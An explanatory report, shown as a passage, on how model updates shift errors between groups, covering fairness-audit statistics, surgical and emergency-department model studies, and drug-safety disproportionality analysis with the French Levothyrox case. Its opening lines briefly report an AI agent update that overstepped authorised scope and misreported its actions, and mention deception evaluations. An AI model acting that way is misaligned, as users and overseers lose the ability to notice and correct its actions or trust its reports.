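These two failures are worse together, because a user has little chance of noticing that an agent overstepped if it also misreports what it did. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had listed respect for authorised scope among GPT-6 Astra's improvements, so the next update would have partly reversed that improvement.

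When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update in 2025, it used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, and they didn't directly block a launch. After rolling the update back, OpenAI promised to treat deception and similar problems as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests looked good. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it stopped a release on those grounds.

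## Who bears the errors after an update

An update can shift failures from one group of people to another even if each type of failure stays as common as before. The longest study of this, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), used records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Ten years of updates to surgical risk models

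Davis and colleagues trained three models on 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs exclude race and resemble those of a risk calculator that US surgeons already use. The researchers then applied two versions of each model to operations from 2014 to 2023, leaving one unchanged and updating the other whenever its calibration got worse. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the predicted outcome.

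A drift detector monitored calibration for all patients together. When it raised an alarm, a statistical test selected the smallest adequate correction to the predicted risks. The mortality model needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Each update rescaled the predictions without retraining the model. Rescaling works much like moving the cut-off above which a patient counts as high-risk.

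The table shows what happened to several subgroup gaps.

| Measure and groups | Gap in 2013 | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission accuracy, women and men | 9.6 points higher for women | Widened | Returned to about its 2013 size |
| Mortality accuracy, women and men | 12.5 points higher for women | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia accuracy, women and men | 9.0 points higher for women | Widened | Widened about as much |
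| Pneumonia calibration error, women and men | 0.4 points higher for women | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |
| Pneumonia accuracy, Black and White patients | 1.3 points higher for Black patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Readmission accuracy, Black and White patients | No clear difference | Stable | Stable |

The pneumonia model shows why the calibration gap between men and women can mislead on its own. Without updates, calibration got worse for men and held steady for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating mainly corrected the predictions for men, which left a wider gap than not updating. Men make up 91% of the operations, so they dominate any correction based on all patients. Someone who compared the two versions only by the gap would choose the one with worse predictions for men.

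Davis and colleagues say in their discussion that updating eased the growing gap in pneumonia accuracy between women and men, but they found no such effect in their tests (p-values of 0.73 to 0.75). The table uses the test results.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to who is harmed when complications are rare, because it mostly reflects false alarms. The 2013 readmission model was more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, but its *sensitivity*, the share of actual readmissions it flagged, was 13.8 points lower for women than for men. Later updates restored the model's overall accuracy but pushed its overall sensitivity below the 2013 level of 69%, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the patients who were readmitted.

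These results are exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends and used a stricter significance threshold of 1% instead of a formal correction. They also looked for straight-line trends over ten years, so the results don't show how any single update affected a gap.

### Updates that add information about only some people

An update can disadvantage a group that no demographic audit would list. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulates an update that adds laboratory results to a model for emergency departments. Three hours after patients arrive, the model ranks them by their chance of admission. About 17% have no laboratory results by then. For comparison, the researchers retrained the model on the same patients without adding the results.

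Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Adding laboratory results raised the share of admitted patients who were flagged from 35.9% to 38.4%. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, the share flagged fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, or from about 167 visits to 38 in each test set. At a second hospital, it fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

Doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so the updated model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. That is true on average, and the update's predictions for untested patients were better calibrated. But it was no better at identifying which of them needed admission, so it moved the whole group down the list. A calibration monitor like the one in the surgical study would have shown an improvement.

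Changing the list worked better than changing the model. Siddappa and colleagues kept the updated scores but gave untested patients the same share of places on the list as after plain retraining. The list then included 18.7% of admitted patients without results and 38.1% of all admitted patients, so this change kept nearly all of the overall gain.

### Measuring a change in the gap

The differences in the emergency department study are large enough to see easily. Smaller changes in a gap are hard to measure, and the obvious method gives biased answers. Ceross and Zhu examine audits that compare an updated model with the original, unchanged model on the same new cases in each reporting period. The audit looks separately at the true-positive rate (another name for sensitivity) and the false-positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the model flags. For either rate, the measure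 is

change in disparity = average over periods of (|updated model's gap| − |original model's gap|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, whichever group has the higher rate. A negative result means that updating reduced the average gap. Since every period has equal weight, the result can be negative even if the latest version has a wider gap than the original.

Suppose the original model flags 50% of the people with a condition in each of two groups, A and B. The updated model still flags 50% in group A but flags 55% in group B, a true increase of 5 points. In each period, the auditor has a sample of 2,000 people with the condition from group A and 500 from group B.

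- The original model's true gap is zero, but chance makes the gap in a sample vary with a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 2,000 + 0.25 ÷ 500), or 2.5 points. Samples with gaps of +2 and −2 would cancel out, but without their signs both count as 2. The average measured gap is therefore about 2.5 × √(2 ÷ π), or 1.99 points.
- The updated model's true gap of 5 points is two standard errors from zero. Samples rarely put it on the wrong side of zero, so overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel. The average measured gap is 5.04 points.
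- The audit subtracts one from the other and reports an average increase of 3.05 points instead of 5.

The same bias can also understate an improvement. If an update removed a true gap of 5 points, this audit would show a reduction of only about 3 points.

Averaging over more periods doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same in every period. With ten periods instead of one, the estimates vary only about a third as much, but they cluster around 3.05 instead of the true value of 5, so the auditor gets a narrower interval around the wrong number. In 2,000 simulated audits of this example, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. The interval still led to the correct verdict, an increase of more than half a point, in 58% of the audits and never led to a wrong one.

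Larger samples within each period reduce the bias. With only 100 people in group A and 25 in group B, the bias in the example roughly doubles, to 4.1 points. An auditor could also average the signed gaps and take the absolute value at the end, which would cut the inflation of the original model's gap over ten periods from 2.0 points to about 0.6. But this measures something different, because equal gaps favouring men in spring and women in autumn would cancel out.

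### More verdicts and more mistakes

The auditor must also choose how to calculate the interval. A common technique is to draw thousands of bootstrap samples from the audit data and recalculate the result for each one. A *percentile interval* takes the middle 95% of these results. A *basic interval* is the percentile interval reflected around the original estimate, so it has the same width.

The choice between a percentile interval and a basic interval can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Suppose the estimated change is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3.4 to +0.2. The basic interval then runs from −4.2 to −0.6. If only reductions of more than half a point count, the percentile interval is inconclusive and the basic interval shows a reduction.

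Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of updates in which conditions changed for one group, then audited the true-positive rate of each history 100 times. Each audit covered ten periods of 1,250 people each.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

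The basic interval produced nearly five times as many correct verdicts, but the share of wrong verdicts rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. In 13 of the 43 wrong verdicts, the audit reported a reduction that hadn't happened. These are probably the most harmful mistakes, because they falsely reassure an organisation.

The basic interval can be more reliable than the percentile interval. In the worked example with the true increase of 5 points, the basic interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 12% for the percentile interval. An auditor therefore needs to test the method on simulated data that resemble the real audit, and to choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise an organisation could try both and publish the one that shows a reduction.

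Even a correctly measured reduction in the gap between groups' error rates may not benefit the group that needs it. Ceross and Zhu also tested models that predict employment from US census records. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points, but the false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When each record counted for the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points. They therefore recommend reporting each group's own rates under both models, along with the population weights.

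### Three standards for a fair update

An audit can measure how an update changed each group's errors, but someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. One standard requires equal error rates across groups, another requires that no group be worse off than before, and a third limits the negative flips in each group. These standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the old version fails on 4% of group A's requests and 10% of group B's, and a developer has three candidates to replace it.

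| Candidate | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B | Negative flips, A | Negative flips, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Y | 2% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Z | 3% | 7% | 1% | 5% |

Only X gives both groups equal error rates, by doubling group A's failures. Y makes neither group worse off and makes few correct answers wrong, but only the group that already had fewer failures benefits. Z reduces failures in both groups and narrows the gap, but the answers to 5% of group B's requests go from right to wrong.

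The case for equal error rates is that the old version may already have been unfair, and a standard that only compares the new version with the old one can preserve that unfairness indefinitely. The main objection is *levelling down*, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) defines as closing a gap by making the better-served group's results worse. X does this to group A, though group B gains something. An update that harms group A without helping group B is harder to defend.

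In *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification*, Ali, Zafar and colleagues (2019) argue that an update should leave no group worse off, and they call such an update *loss-averse*. They draw on research in behavioural economics showing that people judge a change against what they already have and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In one test, a model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers treated a "yes" as the beneficial outcome.

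| Model | Women predicted "yes" | Men predicted "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 26% | 84.6% |
| Trained for equal rates | 13% | 20% | 83.7% |
| Trained for equal rates, with no group worse off | 24% | 27% | 80.8% |

Training for equal rates alone took favourable predictions away from men. Adding the loss-averse rule raised women's rate of favourable predictions much further and narrowed the gap more, but the model made about 3 more mistakes per 100 people. The extra favourable predictions may not help the people who receive them, for example if they lead to loans those people can't repay.

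The loss-averse rule can also shift errors to a type that it doesn't cover. Ali and colleagues tested it on records of people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They measured benefit as the share of unarmed people whom the model cleared. With equal rates alone, this was 72% for White people and 76% for African Americans. With the loss-averse rule, it was 81% and 84%, and accuracy barely changed (from 71.4% to 71.0%). But half of the people in the data were armed, so the share of armed people whom the model missed must have risen by about 9 percentage points.

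Both of these standards concern group averages, so they can't detect errors moving between members of the same group, but limits on each group's negative flips can. These limits matter most when people use a system repeatedly and have learned which of its answers to trust. Ordinary retraining may spread negative flips unevenly across groups. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis et al., 2026) found that repeated retraining changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others.

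In *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) developed a way to train for this standard. The method measures how much each group's results have improved since the old version and concentrates on the group that has improved least. They tested it on a model that recognises blond hair in photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and gender. They first trained the old version to do well on its worst-served group, then updated it with extra photographs from one group at a time.

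After ordinary retraining, 48% of the photographs in the worst-affected group went from right to wrong, compared with 4% under the new method. But training the new version the same way as the old one, with the same emphasis on the worst-served group, gave 5%. Most of the protection therefore came from keeping that emphasis, and comparing the two versions added little.

A limit on negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, does little for a group that the old version served badly. When Bertran and colleagues trained the old version in the ordinary way, it was right on only 37% of photographs in the group it served worst. An update could leave the other 63% wrong without breaking the limit. Preserving individual results can also fail when people compete for places. In the emergency department study, one version of the update kept the original ranking among untested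 patients, but tested patients moved past them, and the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients who needed admission.

No single standard is enough, but a developer can combine them. A sensible minimum is that no group's rate of serious errors may rise by more than a margin chosen in advance. If the gap between groups is already large, the developer also needs a target for reducing it, because the minimum alone would let it persist. Limits on negative flips are worth adding where people rely on particular answers. Hospitals have no agreed guidance on when a change in fairness should lead them to pause a tool, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022).

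### Improvements for people with no alternative

An error does less harm if the person affected can turn to another service. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether updates help in cases where every service fails. It used results from commercial services by companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022. Three services competed on each of the tasks, which were recognising spoken commands, judging emotions from faces and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

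When one service improved, on average only about 10% of the cases it fixed were ones that both of its competitors got wrong, even though such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. Most of the fixes were for cases where people already had a working alternative.

Amazon's text service made 303 fewer errors on one dataset in 2021 than in 2020. It fixed 78 cases that both competitors failed, but began failing 78 others that only it had handled correctly, so the number of cases that all three services failed didn't change. Toups and colleagues write that none of the 303 improvements were on cases that all other services failed, but that is true only of the net change.

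Difficulty probably explains part of this pattern. A case that three services get wrong is likely to be hard, and some such cases may have a disputed or wrong label. In the face data, Toups and colleagues found that services failed together more often on images where human labellers disagreed. But services also failed together on some images that people found easy. Whatever the cause, someone whose voice no service recognises can't solve the problem by switching services.

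A developer can run this check without knowing anyone's race or sex, because it compares results case by case. But it needs competitors' answers on the same inputs, and it can't show whether the people left without a working service have anything in common.

### Missing labels, small groups and overlapping groups

Most of the other methods depend on knowing who belongs to which group, and operators often don't know. Even in the emergency department records, 34% of visits were listed under "other or unknown" race. Operators can identify some relevant groups from ordinary logs, such as people who write in a particular language or whose records lack a test result, and complaints can suggest others.

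Operators can also guess group membership, for example from names, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for 20% of people in each. Then 20% of each guessed group belongs to the other group, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. If the guesses get better between two audits, the gap will appear to grow even if the system hasn't changed.

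Shifts in small groups are hard to detect even when the labels are good. The surgical study included nearly 146,000 operations on women after 2013, but only about 1% of all patients died, and fewer women than men did. That leaves fewer than 40 deaths among women in an average quarter. At that rate, it would take more than three years to collect the 500 cases that Ceross and Zhu assumed for the smaller group in their example. Among Native American patients, there would be about three deaths a quarter. Davis and colleagues included only Black and White patients in their analysis by race.

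Hospitals could pool their data to get larger samples, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest. Pooling several small groups is riskier, because a gain for one can hide a loss for another. For very small groups, reading every case that changed may be more useful than calculating a rate.

People also belong to several groups at once, so a fix that restores a group's overall level may not help everyone in it equally. Reserving places on the emergency list brought untested patients as a whole back to their earlier level. However, the list included only 11.7% of untested Black patients who needed admission, compared with 14.2% after plain retraining and 3.9% after the unmodified update. The shortfall relative to plain retraining is only one or two patients in each test set, and it didn't clearly recur at the second hospital.

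Reporting failure rates separately by race and by sex can hide a disparity. If a system fails for 10% of Black women and White men and 2% of Black men and White women, and the four groups are equal in size, the failure rate is 6% for women, men, Black people and White people alike. Checking combinations of race and sex would find the problem, but every added combination brings smaller samples and another chance of a false alarm.

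### How long an audit stays valid

A fairness audit describes the system the auditor tested, which the provider can change without notice. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls it *version drift* when a provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, and *product drift* when the provider replaces or removes the model.

Even version drift can change an audit's result. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) had Mistral Small 3.2, an open language model, predict from census records whether people were employed. They ran it first with precise arithmetic and then in an 8-bit format that uses fewer computing resources. The share of people it classified as employed rose from 45% to 54%, and the gap in that share between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. The audit allowed a gap of up to 5 points, so the model went from failing to passing.

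That doesn't make the 8-bit version fairer, because it failed this test too when Zhang and Chu adjusted the cut-off so that both versions selected the same number of people. Both gaps were also close enough to the limit for chance to explain the change of verdict.

Smaller changes in arithmetic affected very few people, but not always the same ones. Zhang and Chu slightly changed how another model rounded numbers on two types of graphics processor. This changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on the other, but only about 22 of these decisions changed on both. Changes of this kind altered no fairness verdict in the main tests, which counted every record equally. When they applied survey weights, one gap rose from just under the 5-point limit to just over it, changing the verdict. An auditor can use reruns like these to measure the noise floor for a gap.

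In principle, an audit could also cover future updates. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers an auditor who has a sample of a model's decisions and knows which set of models the owner might switch to. In *weak auditing*, the auditor looks for one model in that set with the same gap as the current one. In *strong auditing*, the auditor looks for all of them, so that the owner can switch between them without changing the gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible, up to a small error, if the set is finite. Strong auditing is impossible if the set is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of decisions on samples of any size.

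This guarantee is limited because the gap Ajarra and Basu focus on is the difference in how often two groups receive a favourable decision, whether or not the decisions are right. They also measure only the size of the gap, so an update that turned a 10-point advantage for men into a 10-point advantage for women would count as preserving it.

An update can also move unequal treatment to a stage that the audit doesn't cover. *Auditing a Moving Target* cites a 2021 study by Mejia and Parker of ride-hailing platforms that had changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a request. Mejia and Parker found discrimination in the rides that drivers cancelled after accepting them, and no longer at the request stage, where earlier research had documented it.

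## How drug safety finds unusual patterns in reports

Measuring an error rate requires a record of successes as well as failures, which drug regulators seldom have for a medicine already on sale. They rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which patients, doctors and manufacturers send in when they suspect a medicine has done harm. Most harms go unreported. In France, an estimated 78% to 99% went unreported between 1997 and 2002 (Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*).

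Because the number of users is also unknown, analysts look for disproportionality instead of calculating a rate (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*). For example, they might check whether dizziness makes up a larger share of the reports about one medicine than of the reports about others.

### Measuring disproportionality

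The calculation starts from a two-by-two table. In the worked example, the new version replaces the medicine and an invented source replaces the side effect. We assume for now that users report every failure.

| | Invented sources | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 250 (*a*) | 250 (*b*) | 500 |
| Old version | 50 (*c*) | 450 (*d*) | 500 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* compares two shares, and the *reporting odds ratio* compares two odds:

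proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 50% ÷ 10% = 5

reporting odds ratio = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (250 × 450) ÷ (250 × 50) = 9

Both results are correct, but they use different baselines. Invented sources became five times as common per request. The proportional reporting ratio divides that factor of five by the relative change in all failures. Total failures stayed at 500, so the result is 5. The odds ratio divides it by the relative change in all other failures, which fell from 450 to 250, so the result is 9. The two measures are nearly equal when the event makes up only a small share of reports.

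The *information component* compares the number of reports of a failure type in one version with the number expected if the two were unrelated. The new version accounts for 500 of the 1,000 reports, and 300 of the 1,000 concern invented sources, so the expected number is 500 × 300 ÷ 1,000 = 150.

information component = log₂(observed ÷ expected) = log₂(250 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.7

An information component of zero means no excess, and each additional unit means a doubling of the ratio of observed to expected reports. The result looks small because the expected number includes the new version's own reports. If half of all reports came from the new version, the information component could not exceed 1, even if every invented source came from that version. In a national database with thousands of medicines, a single medicine usually has little effect on the expected number, so a fivefold excess gives a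 value close to log₂ 5, or 2.3.

A common rule for the proportional reporting ratio is to flag a signal when the ratio is at least 2, the chi-square statistic is at least 4 and there are at least three reports. The usual rule for the odds ratio is that the lower end of the 95% interval must be above 1, and for the information component it must be above 0. The worked example easily passes all three rules. For instance, its odds ratio has an interval of 6.4 to 12.7.

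These measures can work even when most failures go unreported. If users report 2% of the old version's failures and 10% of the new version's, the old version has 1 report of an invented source and 9 of other failures, while the new version has 25 of each. The proportional reporting ratio is still 5. A change in how willing users are to report failures cancels out only if it affects all failure types equally.

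### Why analysts shrink small counts

A database of 5,000 medicines and 5,000 side effects has 25 million possible pairs. Most pairs have an expected count far below one, so a single chance report can produce a very high ratio of observed to expected reports. One report where 0.1 were expected gives a ratio of 10, the same as 100 reports where 10 were expected, although the second is far better evidence.

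Analysts therefore shrink ratios based on small counts toward 1, meaning no effect, often by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts before calculating the information component. The single report then gives 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5, while the hundred reports give 100.5 ÷ 10.5 = 9.6. With the usual approximation, the lower end of the information component's interval is about −2.5 for the single report and 2.9 for the hundred, so only the hundred raise a signal. Shrinkage delays detection of a rare problem only slightly. When 0.1 reports are expected, three are enough to raise a signal.

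Bangard and colleagues use a different score, based on the probability of finding at least as many cases by chance. It ranks 50 cases among 100 patients above 5 cases among 10, which a simple ratio would treat as equal. But this kind of score depends on both the size of an excess and the amount of data, so a slight excess for a widely used product can outrank a large excess for a rarely used one.

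### How one problem can hide another

The shares of all failure types add up to one, so a surge in one type lowers the shares of the others. Suppose that after an update, cases of invented sources rise from 50 to 900, unjustified refusals rise from 150 to 300, and wrong answers stay at 300. Refusals now make up 20% of failures instead of 30%. Their proportional reporting ratio is 0.67, which looks like an improvement even though the number of refusals doubled.

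Leaving out the invented sources reveals the rise in refusals, from a third to a half of the remaining failures, a ratio of 1.5. The odds ratio is 2, which matches the true increase only because wrong answers happened to stay constant.

A surge in reports about one product can also hide a problem with another, which is called *masking*. Suppose headaches make up 4% of the 1,000 reports about one medicine and 2% of the 50,000 reports about all others, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 2. A health scare then adds 30,000 reports about another medicine, and a fifth of them mention headaches. Headaches now account for 7,000 of the 80,000 comparison reports, or 8.75%, so the first medicine's ratio falls to 0.46 and its signal disappears, although nothing about the medicine or its reports has changed.

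Analysts can look for masked signals by removing the dominant product and recalculating. For any side effect, the medicine with the most reports of that effect causes the strongest masking, according to *A conceptual approach to the masking effect of measures of disproportionality* (2014). In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues removed the product that masked most and found 974 more signals in the European database EudraVigilance, some of them true. But they concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. An operator comparing two versions of one AI system is much less protected from masking, because a surge in one type of failure can dominate the whole comparison.

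### Publicity, duplicates and early peaks

Publicity distorts the mix of reports if it draws attention to one type of harm. Suppose two versions each produce 50 invented sources and 450 other failures, and users normally report a tenth of each type, or 5 and 45. After a news story about the new version's invented sources, users report 40% of those and still a tenth of its other failures, or 20 and 45. The proportional reporting ratio is then 3.1, which meets the common rule, though both versions produce the same mix of failures.

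Duplicate reports can make weak evidence look stronger. If a patient, a doctor and a pharmacist all report the same case, one person's illness meets the minimum of three reports. Online posts are even harder to count. Karapetiantz and colleagues warn that patients may post the same message on several forums, or repeatedly on one. Their method also counts a medicine-symptom pair again each time it recurs within a post.

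Reports also tend to decline after a product's launch, as it becomes familiar and people lose interest in reporting. Comparing a new version's first three months with an old version's last three can therefore make the new version look more harmful than it is. The old version's first three months are a better baseline, if the reporting system was similar then.

### A new formula for two million people

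These problems occurred together in France in 2017 with levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid makes too little. Small differences in dose can matter, so doctors adjust the dose for each patient using a blood test for TSH, a hormone that rises when the body is short of thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much.

Levothyrox, the main French brand of levothyroxine, contained lactose, which can react with the drug and weaken the tablets. In 2012 the French regulator narrowed the permitted strength from 90–110% of the labelled dose to 95–105%. *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns* (Chmelařová, Catapano and colleagues, 2024) describes how the manufacturer, Merck, replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid and kept the active ingredient the same. A trial had shown that the two formulas delivered the same amount of hormone on average.

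Merck launched the new formula of Levothyrox in March 2017 and withdrew the old one, so patients had to switch. About 2.2 million had switched by June. By mid-April 2018, 31,411 of them (1.43%) had reported side effects, according to *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2019).

According to Karapetiantz and colleagues, patients nationwide reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, 42% of the year's total, and most concerned the new formula. The figure probably counts reports rather than individual effects, because a typical Levothyrox report listed several. *Spontaneous reporting of adverse-drug reactions as an outlet for patient dismay* (2022) compared 200 Levothyrox reports with 200 about other long-term medicines and found an average of eight effects per report for Levothyrox and two for the others. It warns that the volume of Levothyrox reports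 could interfere with the automatic detection of other signals, as in the headache example.

Disproportionality analysis was poorly suited to detecting the change in Levothyrox. In July 2018 the French medicines agency, ANSM, concluded that the new formula had a similar profile of side effects to the old one but a "totally unexpected" frequency of reports. If the mix of side effects is the same, the proportional reporting ratio between the two formulas is close to 1 for every side effect, however many reports arrive.

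Comparing Levothyrox with other medicines doesn't solve this. Karapetiantz and colleagues tracked the proportional reporting ratio for Levothyrox and tiredness in French web forums from January 2017. It indicated a signal throughout, even before the new formula existed. Tiredness is also a symptom of thyroid disease, and 82% of the mentions of Levothyrox came from one forum for thyroid patients. A separate test for sudden changes in the number of side effects mentioned with Levothyrox detected a rise in August 2017. An operator therefore needs to monitor the volume of reports as well as their mix.

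### The case for publicity and expectation

The timing of the reports suggests that publicity drove the increase. According to the pharmacists' newspaper *Le Quotidien du Pharmacien*, reports surged from 16 August 2017, the day *Le Parisien* published an article about the new formula, peaked around 23 August and were falling by the 27th. Most patients had switched to the new formula months earlier. ANSM considered under-reporting much less of a problem than usual in this case. If the share of harms that people report rises from 5% to 50%, for example, reports increase tenfold with no change in harm.

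The best evidence against serious toxicity comes from health insurance records. ANSM's *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019) summarises a comparison of 1,037,553 people who received the new formula in spring 2017 with the same number of similar people who had received the old one a year earlier. People on the new formula had no specific increase in deaths, hospital stays or sick leave of at least a week. EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019) adds that they did not take more of the medicines used for symptoms like those in the reports, such as painkillers and treatments for migraine or dizziness.

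Medical consultations rose by 2%, but the increase was concentrated between August and October 2017, regardless of when patients had started the new formula. If the tablets had caused the increase, people who switched in April should have gone to the doctor earlier than people who switched in June. TSH tests rose by 31%, but health authorities had recommended extra tests for some patients, so an increase was expected. Use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, also rose, which could reflect either anxiety about the change or the insomnia that many patients reported.

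Expecting harm can cause real symptoms (the *nocebo effect*), so this explanation doesn't imply that patients invented their complaints. Viard, Parassol‐Girard and colleagues (2019) found little or no pharmacological explanation for the rise. Similar episodes followed formula changes in New Zealand in 2007 and Denmark in 2009, where 1% to 2% of patients reported side effects, according to Chmelařová and colleagues. But manufacturers had replaced lactose in those countries too, so the repeated episodes are also consistent with a physical cause.

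Some of the other evidence for publicity is weaker than it looks. Women filed 94.5% of the 200 Levothyrox reports and 60.8% of the 200 reports on other medicines, but thyroid disease is much more common in women, so a large difference was likely anyway. Only about a third of the effects in the Levothyrox reports appeared in the product's official information, compared with two thirds for the other medicines. That is unusual, but a list of eight complaints will naturally include more that are unrelated to the medicine than a shorter one.

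### The case for real differences

Rivière (2018), writing for the French medicines site VIDAL, points out that symptoms peaked in June and July 2017, before the August publicity, which is a good argument against explaining everything by the media. But patients had already started a petition in June, and someone who read the August article could then have traced months of tiredness back to the new tablets. We can't use dates that patients recalled after the publicity to determine whether the symptoms or the publicity came first.

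Blood tests provide better evidence. Among 1,745 patients in the reports with TSH results from before and after the switch, 33% were outside the normal range afterwards: 23% had too little thyroid hormone and 10% had too much. But some patients drift out of range without switching. *Hypothyroidism* (Jansen, Boelen and colleagues, 2023) describes Dutch data in which about 20% of patients with normal levels were out of range more than six weeks later, despite staying on the same brand and dose. The French figure is higher, but it comes from a small minority of the people who reported side effects, and those who felt ill were more likely to have a test.

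The Dutch data come from a shortage of the brand Thyrax, which forced many patients to switch. Among patients who moved to other brands at the same labelled dose, between 24% and 63% had signs of overdosing in their blood tests, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on Thyrax. At least some of these switches therefore changed how much hormone people received. Reports of symptoms also increased.

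Other switches seem to make little difference. In an American study of 15,829 people by Brito and colleagues, 84.5% of those who switched between generic products had normal TSH levels, compared with 82.7% of those who didn't. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the effect probably depends on the brands involved. Neither the Dutch nor the American study recorded symptoms, so neither can show whether changes in hormone levels made people feel ill.

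The unswitched patients in these studies serve the same purpose as a noise floor. In *Impact of Switching Between Different Brands of Levothyroxine*, Saboo, Shah and colleagues (2026) had no such group. They moved Indian patients with normal TSH levels to a new brand, and 78.2% of the 142 they analysed still had normal levels after six weeks. They call the switch safe, and the result is close to that of the Dutch patients who didn't switch. But without their own comparison group, they can't tell how many of the other 21.8% changed because of the new brand. Some of the researchers worked for the new brand's manufacturer.

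Making a drug more stable can also disrupt treatment if doctors had adjusted the dose to the less stable version. Suppose a patient's old 100-microgram tablets had weakened to 92 micrograms by the time the patient took them, and the doctor had found that one a day worked well. New tablets that keep 99 micrograms would raise the dose by about 8%. A doctor quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin made this argument, warning of a temporary imbalance in patients who had adjusted to the unstable formula. Software that corrects a model's mistakes can fail for the same reason when an update fixes those mistakes.

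Chemical analysis leaves the question open. Chmelařová and colleagues found undeclared compounds in Levothyrox and other brands, including products of reactions between mannitol and other ingredients. They didn't test whether these compounds cause symptoms, and some of their samples had expired.

The later fall in reports fits both explanations. By the first half of 2019, reports of serious cases had dropped by 90% although sales were fairly stable, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Publicity had faded by then, but alternatives had also been available since October 2017, and 18% of the patients in the insurance study had changed brand by the end of that year. Reports would also fall if the people who tolerated the new formula worst were the first to switch. Those who stayed had had time to adjust their dose.

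Publicity probably accounts for much of the surge in August 2017, and the insurance records make widespread serious harm unlikely. The switch could still have unbalanced the treatment of a minority of patients. This would also be consistent with the equivalence trial, which measured an average.

### What the equivalence trial measured

*New levothyroxine formulation meeting 95–105% specification over the whole shelf-life* (Gottwald-Hostalek, Uhl and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, in which volunteers took a single 600-microgram dose of each formula on separate occasions, in random order. Repeated blood samples over 72 hours showed each person's total exposure to the hormone. Average exposure with the new formula was 99.3% of that with the old one, with a 90% confidence interval of 95.6% to 103.2%. This was well within the required limits of 90% to 111%, which are stricter than the usual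 80% to 125%.

This result is compatible with large differences in individual patients. If a new tablet delivered 15% more hormone to half of them and 15% less to the other half, the average would hardly change. Similarly, an unchanged error rate doesn't show how many inputs the system used to get right and now gets wrong, or the reverse.

Concordet and colleagues used the published data on the 204 healthy volunteers to calculate a ratio for each person, with and without subtracting the hormone already in their blood before the dose.

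| Exposure with new formula ÷ exposure with old | Volunteers, own hormone subtracted | Volunteers, own hormone included |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.9 to 1.11 | 67 | 170 |
| 1.11 to 1.25 | 26 | 15 |
| Above 1.25 | 39 | 0 |

Only 67 of the 204 (33%) fell within the limits that the average had to meet when the volunteer's own hormone was subtracted, as European guidelines require, compared with 170 (83%) when it was included. Concordet and colleagues argue that total exposure matters to patients, but that healthy volunteers are a poor guide to it. A healthy thyroid can make less hormone when a tablet supplies more, while many patients' thyroids can't.

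The 33% figure doesn't show that two thirds of people respond differently to the two formulas. The amount a person absorbs varies from one occasion to the next, and the trial couldn't measure this variation because each volunteer took each formula only once. If measured exposure typically varies by about 18% between occasions, two doses of the same tablet would give a ratio between 0.9 and 1.11 only about a third of the time.

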